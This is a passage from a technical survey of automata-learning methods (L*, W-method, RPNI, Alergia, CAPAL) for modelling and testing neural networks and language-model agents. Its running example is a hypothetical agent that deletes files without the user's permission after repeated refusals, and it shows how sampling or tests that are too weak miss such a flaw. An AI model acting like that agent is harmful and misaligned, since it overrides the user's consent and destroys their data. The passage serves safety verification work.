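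Learners for stochastic machines keep these probabilities. In 2019, Tappler and colleagues introduced a version of L* for Markov decision processes that compares how often each output occurs instead of comparing single answers. This comparison can take many runs. With the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), distinguishing a deletion rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs of each prefix, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. The learner also can't choose the agent's outputs, so studying what the agent does after three refusals requires runs in which it happened to refuse three times.

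These factors multiply the time and expense of an already long process. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) reports experiments with simulated controllers in which it took 888 queries to learn a simple arbiter, which decides who may use a shared resource, and 1,053,092 to learn a storage benchmark. If each query were an agent run that cost 10 cents and took 30 seconds, learning the arbiter would cost about $89 and take about seven hours. The storage benchmark would cost about $105,000 and take about a year, before any repetition.

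### A language model as an unreliable teacher

*Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) uses a language model as the teacher rather than as the system to be modelled. A person describes a regular language in words, such as "binary numbers divisible by 3", and the language model answers membership queries about it. The goal is to learn the DFA that the description defines, so the language model's mistakes are noise.

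In their noise model, the teacher's answer to a fixed prompt is random and correct with some probability p, which differs from prompt to prompt. An error is persistent if p is below 1/2, because more repetitions then make a majority vote more likely to give the wrong answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of numbers was divisible by 3, and found several persistent errors. They assume, however, that the teacher always answers equivalence queries correctly, with valid counterexamples.

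The CAPAL algorithm asks each membership query once, stores the answer and assumes it is wrong with probability η. To decide whether two prefixes lead to the same state, it compares their stored answers on many suffixes. If they do lead to the same state, their answers on a suffix differ only when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18% if η is 0.1. CAPAL treats the prefixes as equivalent if the share of differing answers is at most this probability plus a tolerance. With m suffixes and an allowed error probability α, the tolerance is the smaller of √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) and a fixed cap. A counterexample's label is always correct, so it takes precedence over the stored answers.

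The theorem covers a target DFA with n states, error rates below 1/2 and an estimate of η that isn't too low. With high probability, CAPAL returns exactly the right language after on the order of n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows as it does for L*, plus a term for the repeated comparisons. The last equivalence query ensures that the final answer is correct, and the proof adds that the algorithm reaches that query. The argument is that each counterexample either separates two more states or corrects the label of one.

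This may not always work in practice. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, CAPAL initially compares eight suffixes with a threshold of 0.3. At 10% noise, the disagreement between two prefixes that lead to the same state would exceed that threshold about 16% of the time, assuming independent errors. The formula without the cap would be much more tolerant, but then CAPAL would miss more real differences. States that rarely differ are also a problem. The deletion agent's q0 and q1 give different last outputs on only one of the 14 suffixes of up to three inputs, ddd. With 10% noise, this raises the expected disagreement from 18% to about 23%, still below the 0.3 threshold. A counterexample can add ddd to the comparison, but it counts as only one suffix among many. The proof relies on a result from the noise-free case, where one difference is enough to separate two states.

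The experiments used GPT-4o and DFAs with 2 to 50 states. LearnAnyway is a 1997 algorithm by Angluin and colleagues that corrects suspected mistakes with counterexamples.

| How the language model answers | Wrong answers (%) | DFAs learned exactly by L* (%) | By LearnAnyway (%) | By CAPAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8 | 39 | 50 | 57 |
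| Reasoning plus a second check | 4.4 | 43 | 71 | 68 |
| Reasoning plus contrasting examples | 4.7 | 54 | 71 | 82 |
| By writing a program once | 1.3 | 68 | 79 | 93 |

Chen and colleagues report using 200 DFAs, but all the success rates are multiples of 1/28 up to rounding, so the comparison probably covers only 28. CAPAL was usually the best of the three learners, though a better way of asking the language model often helped more than a better learner. For example, L* with the program learned more DFAs than CAPAL with direct answers or step-by-step reasoning. The program needs only one call to the language model, whereas CAPAL made 29 to 44 calls per DFA with the other methods.

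Chen and colleagues also tried equivalence queries that miss an existing counterexample up to 10% of the time. CAPAL then usually learned 80% to 95% of the DFAs, and repeating each query up to four times raised this to nearly 100%. Repetition works if the misses are independent, but a tester that never sends four ds in a row will miss the deletion agent's flaw however often it repeats its tests.

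Menaged and colleagues study the reverse task, in which a language-model agent has to identify a hidden DFA by asking queries. They tested six models on 80 random DFAs, allowing twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 85% of the DFAs with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. L* and TTT identified all of them. These results measure how well language models explore an unknown system and don't provide a model of the agents themselves.

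### Learning from confidence scores

If a recurrent network outputs a score, a learner can use it to decide which strings matter. In *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, Wu (2020) considers a system that gives each string x a score Q(x) between −1 and 1, whose sign is the verdict and whose absolute value is the confidence. The distance between the system and a DFA is the sum of |Q(x)| over all strings on which their verdicts differ. If the confidences are scaled to add up to 1, this distance is the probability that the two disagree on a string drawn in proportion to confidence. The task is to find the smallest DFA within distance η of the system, without equivalence queries.

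Wu's first algorithm explores prefixes in order of length. It compares each new prefix with the known ones on random continuations, and either merges it with the closest match or makes it a new state. It runs in polynomial time and, in the case Wu analyses, never uses more states than the best DFA. But its error can exceed η by a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the number of states. The algorithm has only one prefix for each state, so a few misleading answers about that prefix can produce a wrong transition that affects many strings.

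The alternative is to ignore all strings beyond some length, provided their total confidence is at most η, and use a constraint solver to search for the smallest DFA on the rest. The resulting DFA is no larger than the best DFA and has a distance of at most 2η, but the search may take exponential time.

Both methods allow errors on strings with little weight. Suppose the weight of a string falls by a factor of four with every input. The strings on which the designer's machine and the deletion agent differ in their last output then carry only about 0.2% of the total weight. With η at 1%, the designer's machine would be an acceptable model and smaller than the correct one. A user who cares about rare unsafe behaviour would have to give more weight to the strings that trigger it, which requires some idea of what those strings look like.

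### Learning automata from transformers

Transformers that classify whole strings, such as BERT, don't have a state that they update with each symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. The network learns to classify strings as the transformer does and to end each string with a state vector close to the transformer's final internal vector. They then apply the L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

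When BERT had learned a language perfectly, the DFA agreed with it on all test strings. On languages that BERT had failed to learn, agreement was mostly between 69% and 76%, and some of the automata had around 30 states, although the correct automata had fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as a sign that the transformer memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. But the membership queries went to the stand-in, so the extra states could also come from the stand-in's errors.

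The result for parity is especially hard to interpret. The stand-in agreed with BERT on 49.9% of strings, while the DFA learned from the stand-in agreed with BERT on 99.6%. If both figures refer to the same strings, the DFA and the stand-in agreed on only about half of them, so the DFA can't be a faithful model of the stand-in. L* needs only accept-or-reject answers, so it could send its membership queries directly to the transformer. The stand-in would then be used only to look for counterexamples, which the transformer could confirm.

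### Sample needs of active learning, passive learning and training

Fishell and colleagues compared L* with RPNI, a passive method that merges states in recorded runs, and with state-space models trained by gradient descent. The targets were controllers from SYNTCOMP, a competition for software that builds controllers from specifications. L* learned 77.3% of them perfectly, RPNI 56.0% and the state-space models 33.3%. The table gives sample counts for four controllers, with accuracy in brackets.

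| Controller | L* | RPNI | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter | 888 (100%) | 5,000 (100%) | 1,800,000 (100%) |
| KitchenTimerV3 | 11,775 (100%) | 30,000 (93.5%) | 8,100,000 (1.1%) |
| collector_v2 | 4,345 (100%) | 30,000 (6.5%) | 8,100,000 (100%) |
| evasion | failed | 5,000 (100%) | 8,100,000 (82.3%) |

The last column overstates how much data the state-space models needed. Fishell and colleagues multiply the number of recorded runs by the number of passes through them, so 8,100,000 means 900 passes through the same 9,000 runs. The state-space models often had fewer distinct runs than RPNI. The accuracies aren't fully comparable either. For L* and RPNI, accuracy is the share of the learned machine's runs that the original controller permits, while a state-space model had to reproduce every output of a test run.

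L* also had ideal conditions, because the targets were noise-free simulations that it could reset at any time. The comparison therefore supports choosing the inputs when runs are cheap and repeatable. When an agent's runs are expensive or irreversible, a company may already have thousands of recorded conversations, and the comparison doesn't include the cost of collecting new ones.

One result favours queries over clustering activations. The state-space model that reproduced collector_v2 perfectly did not form clear clusters for the controller's states. The clusters scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fishell and colleagues looked at only two dimensions of the state vectors, so the states may be separate in the others. L* doesn't need clear clusters, because it can get correct answers to its membership queries from any network that gives the right outputs.

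## Testing whether the learned machine is right

Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a real network or agent, so the learner has to search for a counterexample. Finding one proves the hypothesis wrong, because the system's observed output differs from the output the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis may still be wrong if the search finds nothing, and how much confidence it deserves depends on how the search selects its tests.

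### Random sampling

The simplest search draws input sequences at random from a fixed distribution and compares the hypothesis with the system on each. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on a sequence drawn this way with probability greater than ε. Then m independent samples all miss the errors with probability less than (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), which is at most δ when m is at least ln(1/δ)/ε.

L* usually needs several equivalence queries, and each one is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis. The standard solution allows an error probability of δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the next and so on, so that the total stays below δ. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, gives the resulting number of samples for the i-th query:

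m_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

For ε = δ = 0.01, this is 530 samples for the first query and 1,154 for the tenth. A hypothesis that passes has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With 99% confidence, it is wrong on at most 1% of sequences drawn from the same distribution as the samples. The samples have to be independent, and each query needs new ones.

For the deletion agent, L* first produces the designer's two-state machine. The shortest counterexample to this machine is dddd. If each sample is a sequence of four inputs, with c and d equally likely, it has a 1/16 chance of being dddd, so the 530 samples are practically certain to include it.

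Suppose the agent gives in after k = 20 refusals instead of three. The shortest counterexample is then 21 consecutive d inputs, and a random sequence of 21 inputs matches it with probability 2^−21, or about one in two million. The chance that 530 samples include it is about 1 in 4,000, and a 50% chance requires about 1.45 million samples. If the sampled sequences have at most 20 inputs, they can't include a counterexample, however many are drawn.

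The PAC guarantee still holds here, because the two-state machine is wrong on far less than 1% of those random sequences. But if real users repeat their request 90% of the time and confirm 10% of the time, a conversation of 21 inputs reaches the unconfirmed deletion with probability 0.9^21, or about 11%. Sampling such users' conversations would reveal the flaw after about nine conversations on average.

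### The W-method

Conformance testing uses the structure of the hypothesis to choose the tests. The best-known version is the W-method, which Tsun Chow described in 1978. Every test consists of three parts, one after the other:

1. A sequence from the transition cover. For every state of the hypothesis, the cover contains one sequence that leads to it, and the same sequence followed by each possible input.
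2. A middle part, which can be any sequence of up to e inputs, including the empty one.
3. A suffix from a set W. For any two states of the hypothesis, W contains a suffix on which their outputs differ.

The tester runs all combinations. If the system has at most e more behavioural states than the hypothesis and passes every test, the two are equivalent.

This is because, if the system passes, the suffixes show that it has at least one state for every state of the hypothesis, so at most e of its states have not yet been reached. Every step on the shortest path to an unreached state leads to a different unreached state, so e steps are enough to reach any of them. One more input then covers every transition, and the suffix after it checks that the transition leads to the state that the hypothesis predicts. If every output and destination is right, longer sequences cannot reveal a difference.

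For the designer's two-state machine, the empty sequence leads to "not confirmed" and c leads to "confirmed", so the transition cover is the empty sequence, c, d, cc and cd. W needs only the suffix d, which gives refuse in one state and run in the other. The real agent with k = 3 has four behavioural states, two more than the hypothesis, so e must be 2. There are seven middle parts of up to two inputs, which makes 5 × 7 × 1 = 35 tests. One of these tests combines d, dd and d to form the counterexample dddd.

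Many of the 35 tests are duplicates or the beginning of a longer test. Without those, 12 remain, and the hypothesis fails only dddd. With e = 1, the hypothesis would have passed every test.

With k = 20, the agent has 21 behavioural states, so e has to be 19. The 2^20 − 1 middle parts produce 5,242,875 tests, or about 1.6 million after removing duplicates and tests that are the beginnings of longer ones. If a run takes 30 seconds and costs 10 cents, running all 5,242,875 would take about five years and cost $524,000. The 530 random samples would take less than five hours and cost $53, but would almost certainly miss the flaw.

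The number of tests grows exponentially because each additional state multiplies the number of middle parts by the size of the alphabet. With an alphabet of 28 symbols, there are 17 million middle parts of length five. The tester also has to choose e without knowing how many states the system has. A tester who suspects that the system contains a counter can guess its limit, but can't tell from the tests whether e was large enough.

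### Comparing the hypothesis with the network's state vectors

Weiss and colleagues use the network's internals to look for counterexamples. As in the classic extraction procedure, they divide the space of state vectors into regions, which gives them a second automaton, the abstraction. To find a region's transitions, they set the network's state to the first vector they encounter there and try each input symbol from that vector. If the abstraction and the L* hypothesis classify a string differently, they run the network on the string to find out which one misclassifies it.

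The search explores the two automata side by side and records which hypothesis state corresponds to each region. There are two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a string that the search has just followed. This string is a counterexample.
- One region corresponds to two different hypothesis states. Because L* always proposes a minimal machine, some suffix distinguishes these states. The search adds this suffix to the strings that led to the region and runs the network on the results. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of them, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about all of them, the region contains vectors that the network treats differently, so the search splits it.

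Weiss and colleagues split a region by training a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side. The search begins with a single region for the whole space, and each split adds only one more. By contrast, even the coarsest grid would divide the space of their smallest network into 2^50 regions.

This makes the method a hybrid of extraction and automata learning. A bad partition can make the search miss a counterexample, but it can't add a false state to the machine, because L* builds the machine only from the network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues also point out that the network may differ from both automata even when the two automata agree completely.

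This can happen with the small network that imitates the deletion agent with k = 3. The first entry of its state vector is 1 if the user has confirmed and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of refusals divided by 3. The search can compare outputs instead of verdicts, and the hypothesis is again the designer's machine. From (0, 0), the input c leads to (1, 0), which is in the same region but corresponds to the hypothesis state "confirmed". The network's outputs on the suffix d match the hypothesis from both vectors, so the search splits the region between them. In the next pass, d leads from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3), which is in the same region as (0, 0) and corresponds to the same hypothesis state. The search has already explored this region, so it doesn't continue from (0, 1/3). It therefore never reaches (0, 1) and accepts the two-state machine.

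Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against accepting a machine that is too small. They always check one accepted and one rejected string that they know in advance. They also make the first split much finer than the others, by cutting the space along up to ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. The finer split would not help here, because (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't differ in the number that holds the count.

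### What Weiss and colleagues extracted

Weiss and colleagues first trained one GRU with two layers of 100 units for each Tomita language. Their method extracted the correct DFA for each of the seven languages in under two seconds. They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random regular languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the extraction ended with exactly the DFA of the training language. In one case, it stopped too early, at a two-state machine that did not match the network well.

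The grid method of Omlin and Giles did much worse on the same kind of network. With two intervals per unit, it hadn't produced a complete DFA after 1,000 seconds, and its unfinished DFAs often had more than 60,000 states.

The comparison with random sampling used balanced parentheses, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere between them. A DFA can recognise this language only up to a fixed nesting depth. Random strings over these 28 symbols are rarely balanced, so a machine that rejects almost everything looks nearly perfect on them. Weiss and colleagues ran L* for up to 400 seconds with each kind of search:

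| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network on training strings (%) | Greatest nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 99.98 | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12 | 2 |
| LSTM | Partition | 99.98 | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19 | 3 |

On the GRU, the partition method found counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), each of which led L* to add one more level of nesting to its machine. It found ten, each within about 11 seconds. Random sampling found only two, and the second took 33 seconds. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced machines that only roughly matched the language, to a nesting depth of three.

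One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepts, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Weiss and colleagues call strings that the network misclassifies adversarial inputs. The LSTM trained on email addresses, which accepts 25.net, also accepts 2hs.net and 5x.nem. The partition method found each of these in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds except the string it was given at the start.

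The search found errors in the email network, but L* could not produce a good model of it. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. It then ran out of time while processing the next counterexample. Weiss and colleagues report that this often happens when a network has not learned its language properly. L* has to reproduce every mistake that the search finds, and each one can require many new states.

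In an extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues also apply the method to networks that predict the next symbol. Such networks can learn from accepted strings alone, so the method can produce a DFA even when no rejected strings are available. Weiss and colleagues again interpret a large DFA as a sign that the network has failed to learn a simple language.

### Black-box tests compared with white-box search

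A small DFA, however, may only mean that the search for counterexamples was too weak. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by running L* on the same networks with three different searches: the partition method of Weiss and colleagues, random sampling with a PAC guarantee, and a randomised form of the W-method. Mayr and Yovine had applied the PAC sampling method to recurrent networks in 2018. The randomised W-method goes to a known state of the hypothesis, continues with random inputs and ends with a distinguishing suffix.

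The networks had two layers of 50 units and were perfect on their training and validation strings. Muškardin's thesis gives the size of the machine that each search produced within 500 seconds:

| Tomita language | States in the correct DFA | Partition method | PAC sampling | Randomised W-method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
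| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it. The network for language 3 therefore has at least 3,945 behavioural states, although the language needs only five. The partition method and PAC sampling both stopped at the five-state DFA because they missed the network's errors. On language 7, the partition method stopped at two states, which is too few for the language. The randomised W-method found adversarial inputs for every language except language 4.

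The ordinary W-method could not have proved any of these machines correct. For the five-state hypothesis on language 3, e would have to be at least 3,940, which would require more than 10^1,186 tests. The randomised version runs only a small sample of such tests, so it lacks the ordinary method's guarantee.

Muškardin measures a machine's accuracy by its size, but size shows only how many real distinctions the learner has found, not how often the machine agrees with the network. The 134-state DFA for email addresses also contained only justified states, yet it was nearly useless for predicting the network's classifications. According to Muškardin, the Tomita networks were very accurate on strings no longer than those in the training set, so the five-state DFA probably predicts the network's classification of a typical short string very well. The large machine is better evidence of how the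 network fails on unusual strings. Each row of the table comes from a single run that Muškardin and colleagues chose as representative.

A second experiment on language 3 tracked the two black-box searches from one hypothesis to the next. Both soon reached the correct five-state DFA. The randomised W-method then needed 1,428 tests to find the network's first mistake, but only 4 to 124 for each later one. By then the hypothesis contained states created by earlier mistakes, and new tests could start from those states. PAC sampling needed between 20,000 and 34,000 tests for each mistake and stopped at 46 states, compared with 431 for the W-method.

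Muškardin gives the PAC sampling settings as ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, with strings of 4 to 20 symbols. With these settings, the formula would stop the third query after 6,685 tests, but the table lists a counterexample at test 33,929. The run must have used stricter settings or counted tests differently.

On balanced parentheses, PAC sampling again found only two counterexamples before accepting a hypothesis. The randomised W-method then showed that this hypothesis was wrong by finding six counterexamples, after 15 to 354 tests each. Muškardin warns that a PAC guarantee can give a "false sense of security" if the sampling distribution doesn't match how people use the system.

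Muškardin also tried a search designed for this language. At each step, with probability p, it chooses an input that keeps the hypothesis in the same state. Otherwise, it chooses one that changes the state. When p is small, it mostly chooses parentheses rather than letters. The search needed 1 to 14 tests to find counterexamples to the hypothesis learned with PAC sampling.

The same choice would work badly for the deletion agent. In the designer's machine, a refused request leaves the state unchanged, so with p = 0.2 the search would rarely send two ds in a row. For k = 20, the chance that a test starts with 21 ds is about 2 in 10^15. With p = 0.8 it rises to almost 1%, and about 100 tests would be enough on average. The randomised W-method has no advantage over uniform sampling here. If it continues for 20 random inputs from one of the two states, its chance of success per test is again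 2^−21, because the two-state hypothesis does not include the count.

A tester who suspects that persistence matters can therefore find the flaw quickly. It also helps to look for violations of one requirement, such as no deletion without permission, rather than any difference between the hypothesis and the system.

### The TAYSIR competition

In these experiments, the researchers had trained the networks themselves on languages they knew. The TAYSIR competition, held in spring 2023, gave participants networks without telling them what the training task had been. The organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 that classify strings and 10 that predict the next symbol (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). The selection included simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and two transformers. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.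 Half of a model's score depended on its agreement with the network, and the other half on its memory use and speed.

The winning team used L* and the Kearns–Vazirani algorithm with the kind of tests described above. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) reports the sizes of their machines. The error rates below come from the organisers and are the share of hidden test strings on which the machine and the network disagree.

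| Network | Training data | Network's accuracy on its task (%) | States in the learned DFA | Disagreement with the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language | 99.8 | 7,708 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Regular language | 99.8 | 8, later 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Regular language | 99.7 | 18 | 0.002 |
| 7 (transformer) | Regular language | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | Proteins | 73.0 | no usable structure | 32.7 |
| 9 | Context-free language | 63.9 | about 200 | 0.7 |
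| 11 | Proteins | 59.8 | about 500 | 0.8 |

A perfect test score doesn't prove that a learned DFA matches the network. The eight-state DFA for network 2 agreed with the network on every hidden test string, but stronger testing led the learner to a ten-state DFA, so the eight-state one was wrong on some strings outside the test set. The 18-state DFA for network 6 had almost no test errors, but stronger testing found many counterexamples, and the learned DFA grew much larger.

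For network 1, the team obtained a DFA with 200 states, then one with 7,708. They reported error rates of 0.12% and 0.075%, but the organisers list the second as 0.075, which is 7.5%, so the first is probably 12%. The organisers had trained the network on a regular language, though the team suspected it had learned a context-free one. The network classified 99.8% of its test strings correctly, so the DFA of the regular language would agree with it on 99.8% of those strings, much more often than the 7,708-state DFA does.

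So a better finite model of network 1 existed, but the learner didn't find it. The learner may have used most of its states to model the network's rare mistakes. The network also reads each string in both directions, and a machine that reads only from left to right can need exponentially more states than a right-to-left machine to do the same task.

Network 8 had learned to tell enzymes from other proteins. The team found no structure in it, and the learner kept adding states to its model without making the model's predictions better. The final model disagreed with the network on 32.68% of the test strings, and the organisers' baseline disagreed on 32.70%. Two other teams had exactly the same error rate as the baseline, probably because all three models gave every protein the same answer.

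Network 11 had learned the same task even less well, but a DFA with about 500 states reproduced 99.2% of its classifications. Giving every protein the more common answer would have matched only 71%. A network's performance on its task is therefore a poor guide to how easily a DFA can describe it.

The symbol-predicting networks output probabilities, which L* can't use directly because they take too many different values. The winning team sorted each network's outputs on the validation strings and divided them into 10 to 200 groups of equal size. Each group became one output symbol of a Moore machine. The machines had between 55 and 1,412 states, and the team won nine of the ten tasks with them.

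Muškardin and colleagues report mean squared errors below one millionth for all of these machines. Errors on this kind of task are generally so small that the organisers rescaled them, which makes these figures less impressive than they sound. On the rescaled measure, the machine for the transformer had an error of 0.144, compared with 0.200 for the organisers' spectral method.

### A simpler way to split regions

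Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud later revised the partition method in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replacing the SVM with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors. If the vectors are h1 and h2, the sign of (h2 − h1) · (x − (h1 + h2)/2) determines which side of the boundary a vector x is on. This boundary needs no training, and in most of their experiments the machine and the partition both stopped changing sooner than with SVMs.

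Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages, using LSTMs and GRUs with 16 units and a limit of ten seconds per extraction. Agreement between the DFA and the network rounded to 100% for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result was for the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA needs 32 states for this language because it has to keep track of the last five symbols. The DFA extracted from the LSTM had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of the strings.

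These figures cover all strings of up to 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and up to 10 for three-letter ones, the same lengths as in training. They don't cover longer strings, where the Tomita networks in Muškardin's experiments made their mistakes. The search for counterexamples has the same length limit, so on the deletion agent with k = 20 it would miss the first counterexample, which has length 21.

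## Learning a machine from recorded runs

Searching for counterexamples requires running the system on new inputs, which is impossible if, for example, a company has already replaced the version of the agent it wants to model. Passive learning needs only recorded runs, but these don't show what the agent would have done if a user had insisted once more, so the learned machine depends on what users happened to do.

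### Prefix trees and RPNI

A common approach, state merging, is to build a prefix tree of the recorded runs and merge nodes that seem to have the same future behavior. Merrill and Tsilivis adapted it for recurrent networks. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) points out that learning a small automaton from a log is NP-hard, so state merging is a heuristic that often finds a small machine but can't guarantee the smallest.

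José Oncina and Pedro García published the classic algorithm for DFAs, RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), in 1992. It learns from a sample of strings the system accepts and strings it rejects. RPNI goes through the nodes from short prefixes to long ones and tries to merge each node with an existing state. It skips a merge only if an accepted string and a rejected string would then end in the same state. A node that can't merge with any existing state becomes a new state.

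Merging two nodes can force other merges. If both nodes have a transition for the same symbol, the nodes those transitions lead to must also merge, or the machine would not be deterministic. RPNI follows these forced merges down the tree until it finds a conflict or runs out of shared transitions. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a version for Mealy machines that works the same way, except that a conflict occurs when the two nodes produce different outputs for the same input.

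Five short runs are enough for RPNI to learn the deletion agent exactly:

| Inputs | Recorded outputs |
|---|---|
| cd | ack, run |
| ccd | ack, ack, run |
| dcd | refuse, ack, run |
| ddcd | refuse, refuse, ack, run |
| dddd | refuse, refuse, refuse, run |

The prefix tree has 13 nodes. The node for c can't merge with the initial node, because d produces run after c and refuse at the start. Merging d with the initial node would force dd and ddd into the same state, but the next d produces run after ddd and refuse at the start. A similar conflict keeps dd separate from both. RPNI merges ddd with c, since the next d produces run after either, and ends with the correct four states. The log contains nothing after cd, so RPNI sends cd to the correct state, the initial one, only because it tries that state first.

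If the last run had stopped at ddd, there would be no conflict, and RPNI would return the designer's two-state machine. The number of runs needed to record one that starts with dddd depends on how often users' messages are d. If each message is independently d with probability 1/2, it takes 16 runs on average, compared with 10,000 if the probability is 1/10.

### Gold's result on positive examples

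RPNI can learn from these runs because the agent is deterministic and the log includes the inputs. Each refusal is then also a negative example, because it rules out a deletion at that point. Many logs contain only a sequence of events, which doesn't show what the system can't do.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone. In his model, the learner receives the strings of a language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

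To see why this can fail, let L_n contain all sequences of at most n refusals, and let L_∞ contain all sequences of refusals of any length. Suppose a learner succeeds on every L_n. A teacher can show it the strings of L_1 repeatedly until it names L_1, then those of L_2 until it names L_2, and so on. Every string in L_∞ eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on L_∞. With negative examples, the learner could name L_∞ until it was shown a sequence of refusals outside the target language.

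This teacher chooses examples to mislead. If the examples come from a random process instead, not seeing an event is evidence that it is rare. For example, if an agent deleted files without permission in 1% of its runs, the chance of seeing no such deletion in 500 independent runs would be 0.7%. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) gives algorithms that use random samples to identify the structure of the smallest stochastic automaton that generates the language. Their running time grows linearly with the size of the sample.

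Like the deletion agent's Markov chain, such an automaton describes the agent and its users together. Any finite log can also lack rare behaviour.

### Alergia's statistical test

Five years earlier, Carrasco and Oncina (1994), in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*, had introduced Alergia, which replaces RPNI's search for conflicts with a comparison of frequencies. Each node of the prefix tree stores the number n of runs that reached it and, for each symbol, the number f of runs that continued with that symbol. Two nodes are compatible if every symbol satisfies

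|f1/n1 − f2/n2| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n1 + 1/√n2)

and the nodes that each shared symbol leads to are also compatible. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The user chooses α. For α = 0.05, the first factor is about 1.36.

According to *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026), the probability that this test wrongly separates two nodes with the same true frequency is below 2α. Lowering α makes this error rarer but makes the test more likely to merge nodes that differ, which only more data can prevent. Implementations label the parameter inconsistently, so a larger ε leads to more merging in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) but less in the software that Cho and colleagues used.

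Suppose a log contains only the deletion agent's outputs, every run has at least four messages, and each message is c or d with probability 1/2. In 400 runs, we expect 100 to begin with two refusals and 50 of these to continue with a third. None of the 50 continues with a fourth, because after three refusals the agent either acknowledges a confirmation or deletes. The frequency of "refuse" is therefore 0.5 after two refusals and 0 after three. This difference exceeds the threshold of 1.36 · (1/√100 + 1/√50) = 0.33, so Alergia does not merge the two nodes. The same difference appears further down the tree when Alergia compares the start with the node after one refusal, or the node after one refusal with the node after two. If the test ignores where runs end, Alergia recovers the four behavioural states.

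With only 80 runs, the two nodes have 20 and 10 visits, and the threshold is 0.73. Alergia then merges all the unconfirmed states, which makes an unconfirmed deletion look like a rare random event that could happen even at the first request. With average counts, Alergia needs about 172 runs to tell the numbers of refusals apart. If users send d only a tenth of the time, it needs about 320,000 runs, while RPNI, using a log with inputs, needs 10,000 on average for dddd to appear once.

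*PrefixGuard* (2026) adapts Alergia to agents based on language models by comparing the risk of failure instead of the frequency of symbols. For each prefix, it calculates the share of cases that fail within a fixed number of steps. It merges two prefixes only if their shares are similar and stay similar after every next event they have in common. If a failure is an unconfirmed deletion at the next message, the deletion agent's risk is 1/2 after three refusals and 0 after a confirmation. These two histories lead to the same behavioural state, but PrefixGuard would separate them because only the deletion after the refusals breaks the rule. *ATLAS* applies Alergia itself to agents, and ProbGuard also learns a Markov chain from agent runs.

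### Recurrent networks with numerical inputs

All these methods need a finite alphabet, but a recurrent network may take measurements such as 1.4 or 3.39 as input. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* handles such inputs by labelling transitions with intervals. The user divides the possible inputs into classes, for example the numbers from 0 to 10 and the negative numbers down to −10. Each node of the prefix tree has at most one transition per class. If one run starts with 1.4 and another with 3.39, they share a transition labelled [1.4, 3.39]. If two runs have the same sequence of classes but the network accepts only one of them, the classes are too coarse and the user has to try finer ones.

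The merging step follows Merrill and Tsilivis, except that each node stores a box (a range for each dimension) containing all the network's state vectors recorded at that node. The similarity test compares the centres of two boxes instead of two single vectors. The recordings must therefore include the network's hidden state, so this is a form of extraction despite the paper's title.

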